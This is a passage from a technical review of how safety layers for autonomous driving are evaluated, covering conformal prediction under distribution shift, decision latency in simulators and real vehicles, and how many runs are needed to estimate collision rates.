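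*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a similar contrast across published systems. It gives a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop scores over seven systems, although the seven pairs it lists give −0.14. Either value could easily be due to chance. A safety-aware score reached 0.90 over eight systems, but its progress component correlated at 0.83 and its collision component at only 0.45. The collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so they barely distinguish the systems, and the closed-loop test penalises slow driving. A strong correlation with a closed-loop driving score therefore does not establish that a metric predicts collision rates.

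All of these studies got their closed-loop results from a simulator. They show which tests agree with each other, but none supports the claim that a ranking also holds on real roads.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, give one reason why a policy with good average results can still fail to anticipate the vehicle it is about to hit. They trained simple classifiers to read a driving network's internal forecasts of where other vehicles would be. In runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last ten steps, or one second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres. When the researchers altered the network's forecast of another vehicle, its plan changed in 113 of 181 cases, often to a safer one. They read these plans from the network but did not test them by driving, so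 the experiment shows that forecasts influence the plan but does not show how many crashes better forecasts would prevent.

### Conformal prediction

A safety layer needs to know how wrong a prediction might be. Conformal prediction answers this with past errors and needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to a car among pedestrians. For a single prediction, say one second ahead, it works like this:

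1. Run the predictor on recorded drives that it has not been trained on, say 99 of them.
2. In each drive, measure how far the pedestrian ended up from the predicted position.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.4 metres.
4. In a new drive, draw a circle of 1.4 metres around the predicted position and keep the car out of it.

If the new drive is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the circle contains the pedestrian with at least that probability, which is called the coverage. In general, with *K* past errors and a tolerated miss probability δ, the radius is the error in place ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

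A car has to stay safe for several steps, however. If each of ten steps has 90 percent coverage, the chance that all ten circles are right may be much lower. It is about 35 percent if the misses are independent (0.9^10), and could in theory be zero if every drive had a miss at exactly one step. The union bound gives a safe answer without any assumption about independence, because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

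$$P(\text{any miss in ten steps})\le 10\times 0.01=0.10$$

Coverage of 99 percent at each step therefore guarantees at least 90 percent for the whole horizon. This requires larger circles and more data. With 99 drives, the 99 percent radius is the largest recorded error, and with fewer drives the method gives no finite radius. Guaranteeing 99 percent for the whole horizon takes at least 999 drives.

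*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) avoids the union bound by building the regions for several steps together. A simple way is to scale the errors in each past drive so that later steps may have larger errors, record only the worst scaled error from each drive, and take the 90 percent quantile of these worst errors.

Even when the coverage figure is correct, it is an average over all drives, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. If 80 percent of drives are in light traffic with 98 percent coverage, and the rest are in dense traffic with 58 percent, the overall figure is still 90 percent. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states this limit for its own guarantee and adds that the robot may have no feasible response even when an object's movements are covered.

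A predictor can also meet its coverage target with regions that are too large to use. In a driving experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a predictor that assumed constant velocity achieved its 90 percent target, but its 90th-percentile error was almost 24 metres. A car could hardly move in a city if it had to stay that far from every predicted position.

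### What happens when conditions change

The ranking argument works only if the old and new drives are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nobody could tell which one was new. Moments from the same drive fail this test because they resemble one another. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore calibrates over whole driving sessions and takes the worst case within each one.

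Nonstationarity breaks exchangeability, but not every change does harm. In the experiment with the 24-metre errors, the researchers calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, and the 90th-percentile error hardly changed (23.9 against 23.7 metres). The errors depended on how vehicles accelerate and turn, which was apparently similar in both cities. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) used artificial data with two abrupt shifts and found that ordinary conformal prediction's running average miss rate rose to about 8 percent, against a target of 5 percent. That average includes predictions made before the shifts, so the miss rate after them must have been higher.

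The car's own driving can also cause the shift. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how pedestrians behave. But *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that once a controller uses the prediction regions, the car drives differently and other road users respond, so the earlier prediction errors no longer describe their interactions. For example, if the car leaves larger gaps, more drivers may cut in.

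Adaptive methods adjust the regions as errors come in. In the best-known one, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the working miss rate α_t changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The target miss rate is α, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. A miss lowers α_t and so enlarges the next region. For any sequence of data, however hostile, the share of misses over *T* predictions differs from the target by at most

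$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the values Gibbs and Candès use (α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005), this bound is 181/*T*, so the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 predictions.

The guarantee applies to this long-run average, not to the period just after conditions change. Suppose conditions shift and every new error is larger than all the stored ones. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, so if the stored errors stay the same, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the region becomes large enough. At one prediction a second, those misses would last about as long as two merge-v0 runs. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the 23 misses to three, but the regions would grow and shrink erratically in normal driving. A region that covers the whole road nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time would also achieve 90 percent coverage.

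Newer methods offer stronger guarantees, but with drawbacks. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines a rule that must hold after every prediction, so later successes can't make up for too many earlier misses. The procedure in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* kept the running average below its target in every simulated sequence, but sometimes abstained from predicting. In a car, an abstention would probably have to trigger the fallback.

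Another approach is to recalibrate for the present conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does this by generating artificial data for the current value of an observable quantity such as traffic density. This method would be harder to use for the aggressiveness of other drivers, which the car can't observe directly.

### Checking FC-Goal's calibration

FC-Goal applies conformal prediction to its context forecasts. After each drive, it computes a score for the latest one-step error:

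$$s_{i+1}=(\hat z_{i+1}-\mu_{i+1})^{\top}\Sigma_{i+1}^{-1}(\hat z_{i+1}-\mu_{i+1})$$

The forecast context is μ, the inferred one is *ẑ*, and Σ is the network's estimate of how uncertain its forecast is. The squared radius ρ² is a quantile of recent scores. In Tomashevskiy's formulas, FC-Goal then uses the same ρ for forecasts from two to at least ten drives ahead.

This would work if Σ grew with distance exactly as the errors do. But the published training loss for the forecaster scores only μ, so the network isn't trained to predict how fast uncertainty grows. In a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of drives. If Σ stayed constant, a region with 90 percent coverage for the next drive would then have only about 40 percent for the tenth, assuming a one-dimensional context and normally distributed errors. Using a separate radius for each distance, set from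 errors at that distance, fixes this.

The second problem is that the filter pairs time steps with later drives, whereas the safety theorem uses the region for the current drive. The step-by-step procedure in the appendix uses the same pairing as the filter's formula, so the pairing is unlikely to be a misprint in one equation. When contexts persist from one drive to the next with probability 0.95, the two versions may differ little. At 0.50, the present context has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting through the next ten drives, and the filter may be guarding against traffic that isn't present in the current drive.

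Correcting the pairing would also solve the first problem, because the filter would then need only the one-step forecast, for which the radius is right. But the forecasts for later drives would no longer affect safety. This fits the component results, in which forecasting added very little.

The theorem guarantees safe clearance over *n* steps with probability at least 1 − α − *nq*, where α is the miss rate for the context and *q* is the miss rate for clearance at each step. If both rates are 5 percent, the guaranteed probability over ten steps is only 45 percent. The theorem also assumes that the clearance forecasts have the right coverage, since the conformal step calibrates only the context.

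Choosing among many candidate actions makes that assumption harder to meet. Suppose 100 candidates are all unsafe, and the network has a 5 percent chance of classifying each one as safe. If these errors were independent, at least one candidate would pass 99.4 percent of the time, and the car would execute it. In practice the errors are correlated and the probability is lower, but the filter is still more likely to pass actions whose clearance it has overestimated. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* addresses this by calibrating the clearance of the trajectory that the planner selects.

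The theorem therefore doesn't explain FC-Goal's low collision rates in simulation, though nothing here contradicts them. Tomashevskiy leaves detailed diagnostics of forecasting and calibration coverage to future work, so the reason for the improvement is still unknown.

### Which numbers to report

Researchers who test a safety layer should report coverage and region size together, and break the coverage down in three ways.

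Coverage can first be broken down by context, because an average can obscure poor coverage in difficult conditions. In simulations in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), methods that used nearly the same region size everywhere had reasonable overall coverage, but their regions missed the true value too often where the data were noisy.

The second way to break down coverage is by time since the last change. If the context stays the same from one drive to the next with probability 0.95, only about one drive in twenty is the first after a change. Coverage could be 30 percent in those drives and 93 percent in the others, and overall coverage would still be about 90 percent. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) offers a useful measure, the number of steps from when recent coverage first drops below 89 percent until it recovers.

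The third is near collisions. Researchers can select the moments when clearance turned out to be small, but this makes any predictor look too optimistic because it picks out the cases that went worse than expected. They should therefore also count how many of the actions that the layer only just approved led to a violation, which measures the errors that the layer acted on.

In a simulator, these numbers can support the mechanism claim, which is that the layer works for the stated reason. Developers can also collect them on public roads at little risk by running the predictor in the background while a human drives. Poor coverage there would reveal a real weakness without a crash, but good coverage would be weaker evidence because other road users would be responding to the human's driving, not the policy's.

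## Can the safety layer decide quickly enough in a real vehicle?

A safety layer can predict danger correctly and still fail to prevent a crash because it decides too late. Many simulated tests can't detect this failure because the simulation pauses while the layer computes. In merge-v0, the other cars move only after the simulator has received the tested car's action, so the layer's computing time doesn't affect the collision rate, whether it takes a millisecond or a minute.

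### Waiting, real-time execution and added delay

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most research with CARLA, the simulator waits for a command, then moves the scene forward by a fixed step, usually 0.05 seconds. This keeps the runs stable, but commands can never arrive late.

On a real road, conditions keep changing while the system computes. *DrivingBench* (2026) is an extreme case, in which general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla. The fastest model took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a motion command, and the slowest took 22.2 seconds. Even with the fastest model, the car typically drove about 4 metres between taking the camera image and accepting the command.

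A simulator can also run in real time, but then the result depends on the test computer. *DriveWLA* (2026) compares real-time runs with runs in which the simulator waits for the same driving system. The average delay of 1.73 seconds in the real-time runs included the time needed to draw the simulated street, which a real car doesn't have to do, so the test probably overstated the delay. *Patronus* (2026) understated the delay because its simulation ran at about half real speed. A median computing time of 10.9 seconds took up only about 5 seconds in the simulation.

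A simple check is the real-time ratio in *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), which is simulated time divided by elapsed real time. A ratio of 1 means the simulation has kept pace with real time. One set of measurements ended with a ratio of 0.97 but had a minimum of 0.04, so researchers need to check the ratio throughout a run, not only at the end.

The third method keeps the waiting simulator but adds the delay afterwards. Ji and colleagues time each decision and make the car skip the updates it would have missed:

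$$n=\max\left(0,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{\Delta t}\right\rfloor-1\right)$$

Here *t* is the computing time, Δ*t* is the simulator's step, the brackets mean rounding down, and *n* is the number of skipped updates. If a decision takes 0.13 seconds and the step is 0.05 seconds, the car skips one update and keeps its old command for two steps. A slow simulator no longer distorts the result, but rounding down favours the driving system by understating its delay. In this example, the old command lasts 0.10 seconds instead of 0.13, and a decision that takes 0.09 seconds would skip no updates.

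### 16,000 evaluations for one decision

Suppose that FC-Goal's filter checks 200 candidate manoeuvres over 10 steps against 8 possible contexts. Each decision then requires

$$200\times10\times8=16{,}000$$

evaluations of the predicted clearance. If each takes 10 microseconds and the computer does them one after another, the decision takes 160 milliseconds. To finish within 100 milliseconds, each evaluation could take no more than 6.25 microseconds. A graphics processor can do many evaluations at once and might be much faster, but in a car it may also have to process the camera images. CPSS compares only a few manoeuvres, so it probably needs far less time.

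At 30 metres per second, a car with a delay of 100 milliseconds travels 3 metres before it reacts. Suppose it brakes at 6 metres per second squared and would otherwise have stopped just short of a lorry. With the delay, it hits the lorry at 6 metres per second (22 km/h).

The delay can also be longer than the computing time. If the car takes a new image every 100 milliseconds and needs another 100 milliseconds to decide, a hazard that appears just after one image won't be captured until the next. The car may then react only after 200 milliseconds, after travelling 6 metres. In merge-v0 the car decides once a second, which leaves plenty of time for each decision but would be too slow for many emergencies. A real car has to decide more often, so it has less time for each decision.

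### How delay changes driving results

In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a camera-based driving system in CARLA. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car collided in 0 to 25 percent of runs, depending on the version of the system. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds and occurred in 83 to 100 percent of runs at 200 milliseconds.

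A change this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 12 runs per configuration, but it may not be due to the delay alone. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the researchers also made the car decide less often. At 200 milliseconds, it made only five decisions a second. Each command took effect 0.2 seconds after the image it was based on and lasted 0.2 seconds, so the image was 0.4 seconds old by the end.

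Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, found a more gradual decline with a different driving system on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes:

| Added delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 0.9% |

The abstract of *SWIFT* gives the score of 80.30 and a decision time of 109.9 milliseconds, but that score comes from the runs without delay. The score of 75.62 is a fairer estimate of how the system would drive at its own speed. The system is also supposed to decide every 100 milliseconds, but its decision time averages 109.9 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2.9, so nearly every decision would be slightly late.

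The delay a car can tolerate depends on its speed, the traffic and what it does while it waits. In these studies, one system failed almost completely with a delay of 200 milliseconds, while the other still completed some routes at 500, so the results don't give a single limit for every car.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the last of these in CARLA. When a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, the car repeated its last command. One driving system, SimLingo, then collided on 80 to 90 percent of routes. In another test, the researchers froze the camera image for up to 3 seconds at a time, but the system kept planning with the car's current speed and position. Collision rates stayed close to normal, so an old image was much less harmful than an old command, at least on these routes. The car would still not see a pedestrian who stepped out while the image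 was frozen.

Collision counts alone can make delay look harmless or even helpful. In the *DriveWLA* comparison, the overall score fell from 41.47 to 29.40 when the simulator stopped waiting, but the collision part of the score improved from 65.80 to 73.30. Route completion fell from 54.99 to 42.70 percent, so the car may have avoided some collisions by covering less of the route. One system that Huang and colleagues tested missed every deadline and never left the start.

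All these results support the claim that delay makes the tested systems drive worse in these simulators. None of the experiments tested CPSS, LILAC+ or FC-Goal, so the effect of delay on their collision rates is unknown.

### Why the slowest decisions matter most

A safety layer with a low average decision time can still have dangerous delays. Suppose it takes 40 milliseconds for 99 percent of its decisions and 540 milliseconds for the rest. The average is 45 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.35 metres in that time, but more than 16 metres during a slow decision. At ten decisions a second, a slow one would occur about every ten seconds.

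The median can also hide slow decisions. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a method that skips some of a driving system's computation. In one system, the method reduced the median decision time from 171.3 to 107.2 milliseconds but raised the average from 138.9 to 155.2, because occasional updates took much longer.

Slow decisions are especially dangerous in difficult traffic. Ji and colleagues found that UniAD, a well-known driving system, takes longest to decide when there is an obstacle ahead. When one of its modules detects a possible collision, UniAD runs an extra calculation to correct its path, which takes more than 150 milliseconds.

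When the simulator counted computing time, UniAD scored 30.69 at an average of 2.31 decisions a second. That was lower than its score at any constant rate the researchers tested, including one decision a second (32.85). The gap is small enough that some of it could be chance. Removing the module that triggers the extra calculation raised the score to 35.89. The time spent on that calculation would not have affected the score in a simulator that pauses for each decision.

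A safety layer could have the same problem in dense traffic, for two reasons. First, it has more objects to check. If each of the 16,000 evaluations measures the distance to every nearby vehicle, 5 vehicles require 80,000 measurements and 20 require 320,000. Second, fewer actions are admissible. A layer that checks 200 candidate actions in random order and stops at the first safe one makes about 2 checks on average if 100 are safe, and about 40 if only 4 are. If none is safe, it checks all 200 before starting the fallback.

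Dense traffic's effect on decision time depends on how engineers write the program. FC-Goal's procedure checks all its candidates before choosing, so the number of candidates doesn't grow in dense traffic. A program that drops a candidate at its first unsafe step might run faster when most candidates are unsafe. Only measurements in dense traffic can show which effect is stronger.

### Timing on a full-size vehicle

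Huang and colleagues also drove a full-size car on a 143-metre route at up to 4 metres per second, with a safety driver on board. They measured the delay from the camera image to the finished plan and set a deadline of 1.2 seconds. A driving system passed if at least 95 percent of its plans met the deadline.

Of six systems measured in the car, five met the deadline when the researchers timed only the neural network, but only three met it when they timed the whole path from camera to plan. For one system, DriveVA, the network took 1.03 seconds and the whole path took a median of 1.50 seconds. Converting and processing the images and passing on the results accounted for nearly all of the difference. Because the car followed each plan until a new one arrived, the image behind the current plan was typically 2.26 seconds old.

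Laboratory timings also did not reliably predict timings in the car. For three of five systems, the network's computing time in the car differed from the laboratory figure by more than 10 percent, even though both used the same model of graphics processor.

| System | Benchmark score | Met the deadline | Completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | No | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | No | 0 of 5 |
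| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.1 | Yes | 5 of 5 |

The benchmark scores plans on recorded drives, where computing time doesn't count, and its ranking was almost exactly the reverse of the result on the road. This is direct evidence against the ranking claim for this benchmark and this car, though it comes from only four systems on one short route. Delay doesn't fully explain the reversal. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, too little to account for five failed trips, and LTF used three camera views while the others used one.

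Slowing down LTF itself gave a clearer test of delay. It completed all six trips with an extra 0.5 or 1 second of delay, but the safety driver had to take over in both trips with an extra 2 seconds. At that setting, LTF's plans were typically 3.88 seconds old, and a car moving at 4 metres per second travels about 15 metres in that time. A car on a motorway covers that distance in half a second, so the 1.2-second deadline would be far too long there.

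### What to measure and report

Lambertenghi and colleagues timed the parts of their small-car test system over 5,000 samples before comparing simulation with reality. A new sensor image arrived every 50 milliseconds. The end-to-end driving system took about 15 milliseconds per decision and the modular one about 20, and both consistently finished before the next image. Commands reached the vehicle about every 50.5 milliseconds. The driving software ran on the same workstation in all four kinds of test, so differences in computing speed are unlikely to explain why the simulated and real results disagreed.

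The published decision times aren't enough to show that a safety layer could decide quickly enough in a production car. They are averages, measured on a workstation with a desktop graphics card instead of a computer in the car. The interval between commands also doesn't show how old the image behind each command is. A car could receive a command every 50 milliseconds even if each one were based on an image from two seconds earlier.

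Researchers who test a safety layer should report four things:

- **Decision times on the vehicle's own computer**, with all its other software running. The report should include the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum, with separate figures for dense traffic and for moments when no action was admissible.
- **Missed deadlines**, as a share of all decisions and as the longest run of misses in a row. *CommonRoad-Game* calls the share of steps that take too long the timeout ratio.
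- **The response to a miss**, such as repeating the last command, following a stored trajectory or braking. An action that the layer approved for the previous scene may no longer be safe.
- **Safety results with the delay included**, next to the results from the waiting simulator. The difference shows how many collisions the waiting had hidden.

Detecting rare slow decisions requires long tests. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerously slow, a car that decides 20 times a second will make one about every eight minutes. A sample of 5,000 decisions would have a 61 percent chance of including none, assuming that slow decisions occur independently.

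To account for decision time in the safety results, researchers could connect the vehicle's computer to a simulator that pauses during each decision, then advances the simulated world by the time the decision took. Adding the average delay to every decision would leave out the long delays. Drawing delays at random from the measured times would include them, but would no longer match them to the traffic that caused them.

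An experiment's total computing time doesn't show how quickly the system makes each decision. The LILAC+ experiments used 750 CPU-hours, or 2.7 million seconds of processor time. That would average 0.1 seconds per decision if there were 27 million decisions, but 0.001 seconds if there were 2.7 billion. Even with the right number of decisions, the average would include time spent on training and running the simulator. Training time doesn't determine reaction time, so a policy that trained in an hour may still be too slow to drive.

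## How many simulated runs are enough, and how can road data be added?

Even a simulator with realistic delays, perception errors and traffic can give the wrong collision rate because of sampling error and simulator bias. Sampling error arises because a limited number of runs may happen to contain unusually many or few collisions. Simulator bias is the difference between the collision rate in the simulator and the rate on the road. More runs reduce sampling error but not simulator bias.

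Suppose a car would collide in 3 percent of merges on the road but in only 2 percent in the simulator. After 400 simulated merges, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the result is still compatible with the true road rate. After 40,000, the margin is 0.14 points, and the result seems to rule out the true road rate. The simulator's bias can be far larger than the one point in this example, as it was in the model-car experiment.

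### How many runs does a collision rate need?

A car that never collides in a test may still have a collision rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent limit is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a collision, the limit is about 0.3 percent. In merge-v0, where a run covers 340 metres, that rate equals one collision every 113 kilometres, so a system could complete all 1,000 runs without a collision and still be a terrible driver.

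The rule assumes that the team chose the software version and the number of runs in advance. If a team tests 14 versions that each collide in 0.3 percent of runs, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one completes 1,000 runs without a collision. Reporting only that version would make the software look safer than it is.

When collisions do occur, the precision depends mainly on how many the researchers observe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, give a formula for the number needed to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ of its value with 95 percent confidence:

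$$x=\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For a margin of 20 percent, *x* is 96. Dividing by the collision rate, with a small correction because a run can have at most one collision, gives the number of independent runs:

| Collision rate in the CPSS tests | Runs needed for a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.0822 (average without the layer) | 1,100 |
| 0.0069 (average with the layer) | 13,800 |
| 0.0005 (merge-v0 with the layer, no change in conditions) | 192,000 |

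The safer the car, the more runs it takes to measure its collision rate. Showing that the layer works takes far fewer. In 300 runs without the layer and 300 with it, the expected numbers of collisions are 25 and 2, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing two good layers takes more runs. If another layer had twice the collision rate of CPSS, a researcher would need about 3,400 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

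Tomashevskiy doesn't give the number of runs or seeds for CPSS, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. If the rate of 0.0005 is the share of runs that ended in a collision, the setting with that rate must have had at least about 1,800 runs, because one collision in fewer runs would round to a higher rate.

### Time steps, runs and seeds

The sample size in these calculations is the number of independent runs. A thousand merge-v0 runs contain about 11,000 time steps, but a car that is too close to a lorry at one step will probably still be too close at the next. Counting near misses per step and treating the steps as independent could make the margin of error look up to 3.3 times smaller than it is (the square root of 11, the approximate number of steps per run). Repeating a run with the same random numbers also adds no information if the software always responds in the same way.

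A training seed is a different unit again, because each seed produces a new policy. Suppose a researcher trains three policies with the same method, and they collide in 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 percent of runs. The average is 0.7 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the method's average goes from zero to about 2.3 percent. Running each policy a million more times would hardly narrow the interval, because its width comes from the differences between policies.

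With only a few seeds, it is also easy to miss an occasional bad policy. If three seeds all produce good policies, up to 63 percent of the policies the method produces could still be bad, at the same 95 percent confidence. With ten good policies, the limit is 26 percent. FC-Goal used three seeds per algorithm and LILAC+ used ten.

A claim about a training method needs tests of policies trained with many random seeds. A company that installs one policy in its cars can test only that policy, over many runs, but it needs to test again when it trains a new one.

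### Testing only on the road

Road tests have no simulator bias, but serious crashes are too rare to measure quickly. Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

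Less serious events require fewer test miles. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires about 1.6 million miles without a crash.

A larger fleet would also help. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, calculates that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is mass deployment rather than a test before release, and at the human fatality rate, 96 people would die before the estimate was complete. The calculation also assumes the software doesn't change in those 14 years.

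### Importance sampling

Importance sampling speeds up simulated testing by simulating rare dangers more often than they occur in reality, then correcting the results for the increased frequency.

1. In ordinary simulated traffic, the driver ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 runs. The tested car then crashes 20 percent of the time, and it never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 runs, and measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 4.8 million runs.
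2. The tester makes the driver ahead brake hard in half of the runs.
3. In 1,000 runs, about 500 include hard braking and about 100 end in a crash. The uncorrected crash rate is 10 percent, which is 5,000 times too high.
4. The tester gives each crash a weight, which is the ordinary probability of the event divided by its probability in the test. Here it is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.
5. The corrected rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, as in ordinary traffic.

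In general, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I_i$$

where *P* is the probability of the events *x* in ordinary traffic, *q* is their probability in the test, and *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. In the example, about 860 runs give the precision that would otherwise take 4.8 million.

The method works badly if the tester overlooks a danger. In the example, a run without hard braking has a weight of about 2. If the car unexpectedly crashed in one such run, that crash would add 0.002 to the estimate, 100 times the rate from all the other crashes combined. The tester would know that something was wrong but would have no usable estimate. If every run included hard braking, the test could never produce this crash, and the estimate would be too low without any warning. Every situation in which the car might crash must therefore have some chance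 of appearing in the test.

### Accelerated tests since 2023

In real traffic, it is hard to decide which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning learned almost nothing, so they removed the moments when the other vehicles' actions could hardly affect the chance of a crash. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78 percent of the time steps.

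Ordinary simulation of that highway needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to reach a margin of 30 percent, while the accelerated test needed about 91,000. The accelerated test produced 3.21 crashes per 1,000 runs before weighting, and weighting reduced this to roughly the ordinary rate of 1.58 per 10 million.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same margin after 156 and 117 tests. Each would have needed more than 20 million tests in ordinary virtual traffic. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the accelerated test has the same expected result as the ordinary simulation, so the estimates still contain any bias in that simulation. The tests varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles but not, for instance, the weather.

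A newer version is meant to make simulated traffic crash as often as real traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust how often drivers make each kind of error until each type of crash is about as common as in real statistics.

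*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This match is weak evidence of realism, because the researchers had tuned the simulated traffic to crash statistics. A better check would be to tune it on some years or cities and predict the crashes in others.

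They then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site. It crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A car this unsafe hardly needs an accelerated test, since about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation would measure its crash rate to within 20 percent. A car as safe as a human driver would need 32 million miles, so the method is mainly useful for systems much safer than Autoware.

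Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real car on the physical track, again with virtual traffic. They gave the software the true positions of all objects, so the tests did not include perception errors.

### If the assumed frequencies are wrong

Importance sampling can't correct a wrong assumption about how often dangers occur. If drivers brake hard in 1 in 2,000 runs instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate. The simulated results would not show this error.

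Rare behaviour is hard to model because most recorded driving is ordinary. According to *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), simulations that describe variation in driving with a bell curve consistently underestimate crash risk. When the simulations instead used a curve that makes extreme behaviour more likely, their crash rate did not differ significantly from the real one.

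A simulator can match the real crash rate and still produce unrealistic crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports an emergency response in 22 percent of its generated crashes, compared with 32 percent of real ones. When the crashes were generated without information from real crash records, the figure fell to 12 percent. If simulated drivers try to avoid a crash less often than real ones, the tested car will be in some crashes that a real driver would have prevented.

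Even correct frequencies can go out of date because driving conditions change over time, which is called nonstationarity. Drivers may brake hard more often when roadworks begin or when automated cars become common. If a team learns the new frequency, it can sometimes reuse its old runs. In the example, it would change the weight from 0.0002 to 0.001 and get the new crash rate without another simulation. This works only if the tested car is unchanged and hard braking is as dangerous as before. On a newly wet road, the 20 percent crash probability would no longer apply, and the team would need new runs.

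*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, regardless of how often each scenario occurs. This measure doesn't change when a dangerous scenario becomes more common. But a danger that drivers meet every day counts the same as one they meet once in a lifetime, so the measure can't support a crash-rate claim without data on how often scenarios occur.

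### Combining simulated and road tests

A team can also use road tests to correct its simulation results. Suppose it measures how close its car comes to other vehicles in 100 road drives, and the average is 10.0 metres. It then simulates the same 100 drives and gets 9.0 metres. In 10,000 further simulated drives, the average is 9.4 metres. The car therefore seems to have come 0.4 metres closer to other vehicles in the 100 drives than it usually does, so the team can raise its road estimate to 10.4 metres. The simulated distances are a metre too short, but this error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

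This method is called control variates. The formula that Luo and colleagues use in *Sim2Val* is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Here *F* is the road result and *G* the simulated result for each of *n* paired drives, *G′* is the result of each of *k* additional simulated drives, and β sets how strongly the simulation influences the estimate (1 in the example). With the best β, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the road drives alone, is

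$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. If ρ is 0.9 and *k* is very large, the variance falls to 1 − 0.81, or 19 percent. The road drives are then worth about five times as many without simulation. If the team adds only as many simulated drives as it has pairs, the variance falls to just 60 percent.

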